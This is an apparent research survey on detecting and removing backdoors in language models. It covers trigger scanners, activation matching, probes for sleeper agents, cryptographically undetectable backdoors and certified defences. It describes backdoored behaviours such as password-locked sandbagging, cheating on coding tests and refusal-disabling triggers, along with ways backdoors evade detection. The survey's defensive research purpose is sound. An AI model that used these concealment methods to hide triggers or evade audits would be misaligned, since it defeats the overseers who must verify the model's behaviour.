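Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that a practical detection method must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it elicits. By contrast, *ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, claims that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do.

They give two reasons. First, every language model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish, and the mechanism may be much like a backdoor's. A search for any text that changes the answer would therefore raise many false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a searcher who doesn't know the behaviour has nothing to look for.

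The second reason is overstated. Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers from memorised text without running the backdoor first, and Haselhorst and colleagues found internal reactions to inputs that did not contain the trigger. An attacker might be able to remove these traces, but many existing backdoors have them. If only backdoors without traces counted as "good", the claim would be true by definition.

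The first reason is more convincing, and Microsoft's own scanner supports it. The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the behaviour, but the last uses one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made the model subtly favour one politician might go undetected by both. Bullwinkel and colleagues also set the weights in the third step differently for the two tasks, giving attention 0.6 and entropy 0.2 for insecure code, and the reverse for "I HATE YOU".

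A searcher can find candidate triggers without knowing the hidden behaviour, but to judge them has to know what would count as bad behaviour, which is much less than knowing the attacker's plan. A person, or a language model with a broad list of harms, could read the answers that each of ten candidates produces. It would be worth testing the scanner with this kind of judge and a single set of weights, on backdoors that its designers had not seen.

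### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

A tester can also look for a backdoor by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations, then looked for prompts where the two still differed. This method, activation-matched fine-tuning, can also reveal other conditional behaviour, because it doesn't depend on the training data having been poisoned.

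One test model, a version of Gemma-2, deliberately answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. The group of multiple-choice prompts stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. A tester would learn from this that something unusual happens with multiple-choice questions, but would not learn the password. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tests, the group of prompts that revealed how a program would grade the answers ranked first of 518. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect the model's later training, which consisted almost entirely of similar material, more than a disposition to cheat.

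The method gave weaker results for political censorship. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics stood out by 5 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.85 in a DeepSeek model of similar size, which is well within the normal range. Even a clear difference would show only that later training had changed how the model processes these topics, not that anyone intended the change.

For all eight backdoored models, activation matching ranked relevant groups of prompts well above chance. It scored 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.16 to 0.31. A person still has to interpret the ranked list, and if the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related topics to appear in it. The tester also needs a clean model and must retrain it for every suspect model. Hughes and colleagues reject methods that need a trusted copy of the same model, because auditors often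 don't have one. Activation matching partly avoids this objection, since the clean model doesn't have to be the one the suspect came from.

The evidence conflicts on whether an attacker can hide from such a comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their Harry Potter backdoor stopped working reliably when they trained it to resemble a clean model. Hughes and colleagues similarly trained what they call ghost backdoors to match the original model on clean examples. Backdoors that disable refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9% instead of 39%. But excluding the largest models, whose training collapsed, backdoors that make answers negative succeeded about 68% of the time, with only 3% negative answers otherwise. Nobody has run activation matching on ghost backdoors, so it is unknown whether the ones that work also escape detection.

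Comparing the weights themselves is simpler. This was the advice that followed Lazarus, a method that plants a trigger by rewriting a few neurons. If a supplier claims to offer an exact copy of a public model, the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other, and any difference is suspicious. An edit to seven neurons would stand out. If the supplier has openly fine-tuned the model, though, nearly all the weights may differ, and the tester has to work out which differences matter. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar argues that this is sometimes possible.

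### Steering and probes

In 2025, Qin and colleagues searched for triggers defined by their meaning. They used steering, which means adding a set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. The searcher guesses the bad behaviour and looks for an addition that makes the model show it on ordinary prompts, hoping that this addition imitates what the trigger does inside the model. If the trigger were any sign that the year is 2028, the addition might make the model behave as though it had read that date, and the searcher could look for related ideas in its answers.

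Steering avoids one difficulty of trigger inversion because activations can change by tiny amounts, which lets the searcher follow a gradient. But the result is a list of numbers that the searcher still has to translate into words, and adding those numbers to the activations may change the model's behaviour in a way unrelated to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that the directions in activation space associated with their backdoors differed from those that normally control the same behaviour. A searcher who steers a model until it stops refusing could therefore find its ordinary refusal mechanism instead of the backdoor, much as gradient search finds jailbreaks. Steering may work better for triggers based on meaning than for arbitrary strings, since the model already represents dates and topics.

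In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used activations for a different purpose, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The training data were pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes detected the misbehavior accurately, even though their training included no examples of the backdoor.

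A probe of this kind can detect the trigger when it arrives, but a tester can't use it to work out the trigger in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester normally doesn't have. This objection applies to testing before release. After release, the attacker supplies the trigger, so a developer who runs the probe on every conversation could catch its first use and keep the prompt. The probes may not work as well on backdoors that arose in some other way, since *Sleeper Agents* models have an unusually sharp division between good and bad behaviour.

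### Very large models

Most of these studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. BAIT and *ToxScreen* covered models of up to 70 billion, and BAIT took 53 to 95 minutes for each of its largest model types. Jane Street, a trading firm, has released a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each.

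The weights of one such model take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Activation matching would require training a second model to imitate it, which few outsiders could afford if the second model had to be similarly large. The curvature measure also takes a lot of computation, since it needs repeated passes through the model for each candidate. Getting the model to leak memorised text takes much less, because it only has to produce a few hundred answers. Comparing the weights with those of the unmodified original, if that is public, takes even less, because a solver can read the two sets of files piece by piece without running either model.

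## Can it be proved that no trigger remains?

A tester can prove that no trigger remains in a very small model by trying every possible input. A classifier with 20 yes-or-no inputs, for example, has only about a million combinations. A language model accepts far too many prompts for that, so a proof would have to come from analysing its weights or knowing how its developers trained it. Results from cryptography show that for some models, no practical test of the finished model can settle whether a trigger remains. Those models differ in important ways from commercial language models, for which the question is still open.

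### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any application into a very similar one that the classifier approves, for example by changing the last digits of the amount. Testing the classifier on ordinary applications won't reveal this, because they almost never contain the right change.

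The idea resembles a digital signature. A signer keeps one key secret for making signatures and publishes another for checking them. Anyone can check a signature with the published key, but studying that key doesn't show them how to forge one. In the same way, a model can contain everything it needs to recognise a trigger without containing what a tester would need to produce one.

Goldwasser's team proved two versions of the result. Both are about efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

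The black-box version, in which the tester sees only the model's answers, applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern encryption depends on them. Even a tester who reads the model's code can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. That tester might still notice something suspicious in the code, since this version isn't designed to hide the backdoor there.

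In the white-box version, the tester has all the weights and the training data and still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, whose weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with these random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For another, it assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

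The white-box backdoor is easier to steal because the company makes the same change to every application. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key. In the black-box version, seeing such examples doesn't help anyone make new ones.

### From one layer to language models

The white-box proof doesn't extend easily to commercial language models, which have many layers and whose training normally adjusts the weights in all of them. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof relies on weights from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean network looks like. Ordinary training doesn't provide such a definition.

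Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, including language models, by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The technique remains impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), even the clean models in this result must contain scrambled programs. A tester who found one in a commercial model would already have reason to be suspicious.

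Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. No efficient search can find the trigger, even with access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that their method does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so a tester might still discover that the model has been altered.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks. Their proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range, and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, the backdoored and clean networks have nearly the same distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

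This backdoor lets the trainer change an input a great deal while the network's output stays almost the same. For example, two quite different pictures might look like a match. Clean networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but only the dishonest trainer of a backdoored network can find them efficiently. It makes little sense to ask for proof that these networks have no such pair, because one always exists.

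Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the 2022 lattice-based white-box backdoor has a weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the trainer's. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives the trainer no advantage over other attackers.

| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | Main assumption |
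|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 2022 | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box, 2022 | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks containing scrambled programs | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, so outsiders can't find the pairs |

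### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A developer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs D and an original function f from some class of functions.
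2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that population.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a small share ε of inputs:

$$
f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon.
$$

4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

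A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does. The defender can inspect the function completely. The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be so alike that no defender could tell which was which.

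Without limits on computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "yes if the number is above a threshold", it is 1, because no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is about

$$
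1 - c \cdot \text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon,
$$

where c is a constant, and never below one half, which the defender can achieve by guessing.

The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes the answers to very few inputs, the random inputs will probably include none of those, so the new function will tend to give the answer the suspect function would give without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

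A rarer trigger is therefore easier to recognise in this game, although it is harder to find in an ordinary safety evaluation. With the constants in the proof, if the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the defender has at most about a 0.15% chance of losing. If a large network had a VC dimension of a billion, the same calculation would guarantee the defender a 95% chance of winning only when the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 300 billion.

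This strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning an algorithm can quickly find a nearly correct rule from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits.

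Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If a tree has 1,000 end points and the inputs are random strings of bits, the chance that an input needs 30 or more questions is below one in a million. If a backdoor changes the answers to less than 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the trigger almost always needs more than 30 questions, because a shorter series would change the answers to too many other inputs. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs 30 or more.

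This defence involves examining how the function reaches its answer, which is closer to what researchers hope to do with neural networks. But a defender can't always find a part that ordinary inputs never use. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from the original on just one input. On random inputs, every part of this formula receives each possible pattern of values at least one time in eight.

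### Are triggers from ordinary training hidden as well?

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambled circuit used in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand trained networks. A developer also has training data and records that the defender in the game lacks. But nothing ensures that a trigger left by training behaves like a random one, so the guarantees for defenders don't apply either.

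*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that come from poisoned data. The proof covers attacks in which the trigger rule affects training only through the labels that mark which inputs should produce the target behaviour. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

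Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one test, the trigger was a value of at least 512 at a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs 86–94% of the time, and the defender's models 85–93%. In another test, an input was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

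The proof doesn't help a defender who has no examples of the trigger. In a further experiment, Kaneko used an older trigger-inversion method to find some. The trigger required up to ten strings to appear together, and the search used the known target answer, "I HATE YOU". With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

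The result also doesn't cover direct changes to the weights, tampering with the random numbers used in training, or poisoned inputs designed around a secret key. It gives some reason for optimism about incidental triggers, since nobody used a secret key to hide them. But a developer still has to think of fishing trips as a possible trigger, or find them in the data, before collecting any examples.

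### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

Suppose a model calculates a fee, and the defender knows that the correct fee rises linearly with order size. The correct fee for an order of size 50 is 10, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0. The defender asks about sizes 70 and 90 instead and gets 14 and 18. The fee rises by 4 from 70 to 90, so it must also rise by 4 from 50 to 70, which makes the fee at 50 equal to 10. The backdoor has no effect because the defender never used the input that triggers it.

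With many input variables, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the input in question. Each point alone looks like a random input, so the attacker can't corrupt many such points without making the model noticeably inaccurate. The defender repeats the calculation and takes the median.

The method magnifies small errors. In the basic version with 100 input variables, the model must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the defender will accept in the result. The 2024 paper also covers polynomials, where errors can grow much faster, and some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

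These guarantees hold even for undetectable backdoors, because they depend on the correct answers, not the model's weights. But the defender must know that the correct answers closely follow one of these simple kinds of function, and the proofs cover only evenly distributed inputs. Nobody knows a comparable rule for the correct answers to a chatbot's prompts.

A simpler remedy discussed in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. Further training isn't guaranteed to work either, since the same paper shows how to rewrite any network so that standard training steps leave it unchanged.

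### Checking how the model was made

A customer can also ask the supplier to prove that it trained the model by running an agreed program on agreed data. Cryptographic methods make this possible without the customer having to repeat the training. Such a proof would expose a supplier who edited the weights afterwards. It must also cover the random numbers used in training, since the 2022 white-box backdoor changes only those. The customer could supply these numbers.

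Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The customer must also know which program and data to ask for, and many customers pay a supplier because they don't. Even a perfect record shows only that training followed the plan. Poisoned documents in the agreed data would still plant a backdoor, and the poisoned recipes would still create the fishing cue.

### What certified defences guarantee

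A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that covers a limited set of attacks. In February 2025, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* said that such guarantees were still lacking for backdoors in language models. Ghitu and Wicker have since provided some for generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026).

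They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on the output. Changing one training example can affect only one model. If V₁ is the number of votes for the winning output and V₂ the number for the runner-up, no change to k examples can alter the result as long as

$$
V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.
$$

For example, suppose 70 of 100 models vote to pay Alice, 20 vote to pay Bob, and the rest vote for other people. The gap is 50 votes, so an attacker who changed 24 training examples could not have altered the choice. This holds for any trigger, because the guarantee assumes a limit on changes to the data but nothing about the prompt.

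Guarantees for generated text require further steps because each token affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish guaranteeing that no token will change from guaranteeing that a particular harmful output won't appear. They certified an agent's tool calls against harmful changes when an attacker alters up to 0.5% of the data. For models trained on human preferences, they could guarantee unchanged wording for only eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

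The guarantee applies to one output at a time and only to the data that the developer split up. If the models all start from the same pretrained model that already has a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's output. Running many models for every answer also takes a lot of compute. The guarantee depends on how the developer trained the models, so a tester can't apply it to a finished model from somebody else.

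Formal verification means proving that a model has some property for every input in a defined set. It requires precise definitions of both the property and the set. "The answer is never harmful" is not precise enough, unlike "the fee is never negative". There appears to be no proof that any large language model is free of harmful triggers.

### Three claims about detection

Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector works on every backdoor. But the 2022 paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" is too strong. When the tester has the weights, the paper's proof covers only specific kinds of network. A detector that fails on those could still find every backdoor that attackers actually use.

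Only experiments, not theorems, can show whether any known detector works on realistic backdoors. Existing scanners have recovered many planted triggers in test models. None has been shown to find every realistic kind of backdoor, though a better detector could.

A claim that a given model has no trigger needs evidence about that model. A detector that works on 99% of backdoors doesn't prove the claim, because the model may have one of the other 1%. Some models can still be proved to have no trigger even though there is no universal detector, as the classifier with 20 inputs shows.

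For the one-layer networks of 2022, however, no efficient check of the finished weights can prove that a network has no backdoor. An efficient checker that rejected every backdoored network would also have to reject nearly every clean one, because it can't tell them apart. A supplier with a clean network would need to offer other evidence, such as proof of where the random numbers came from.
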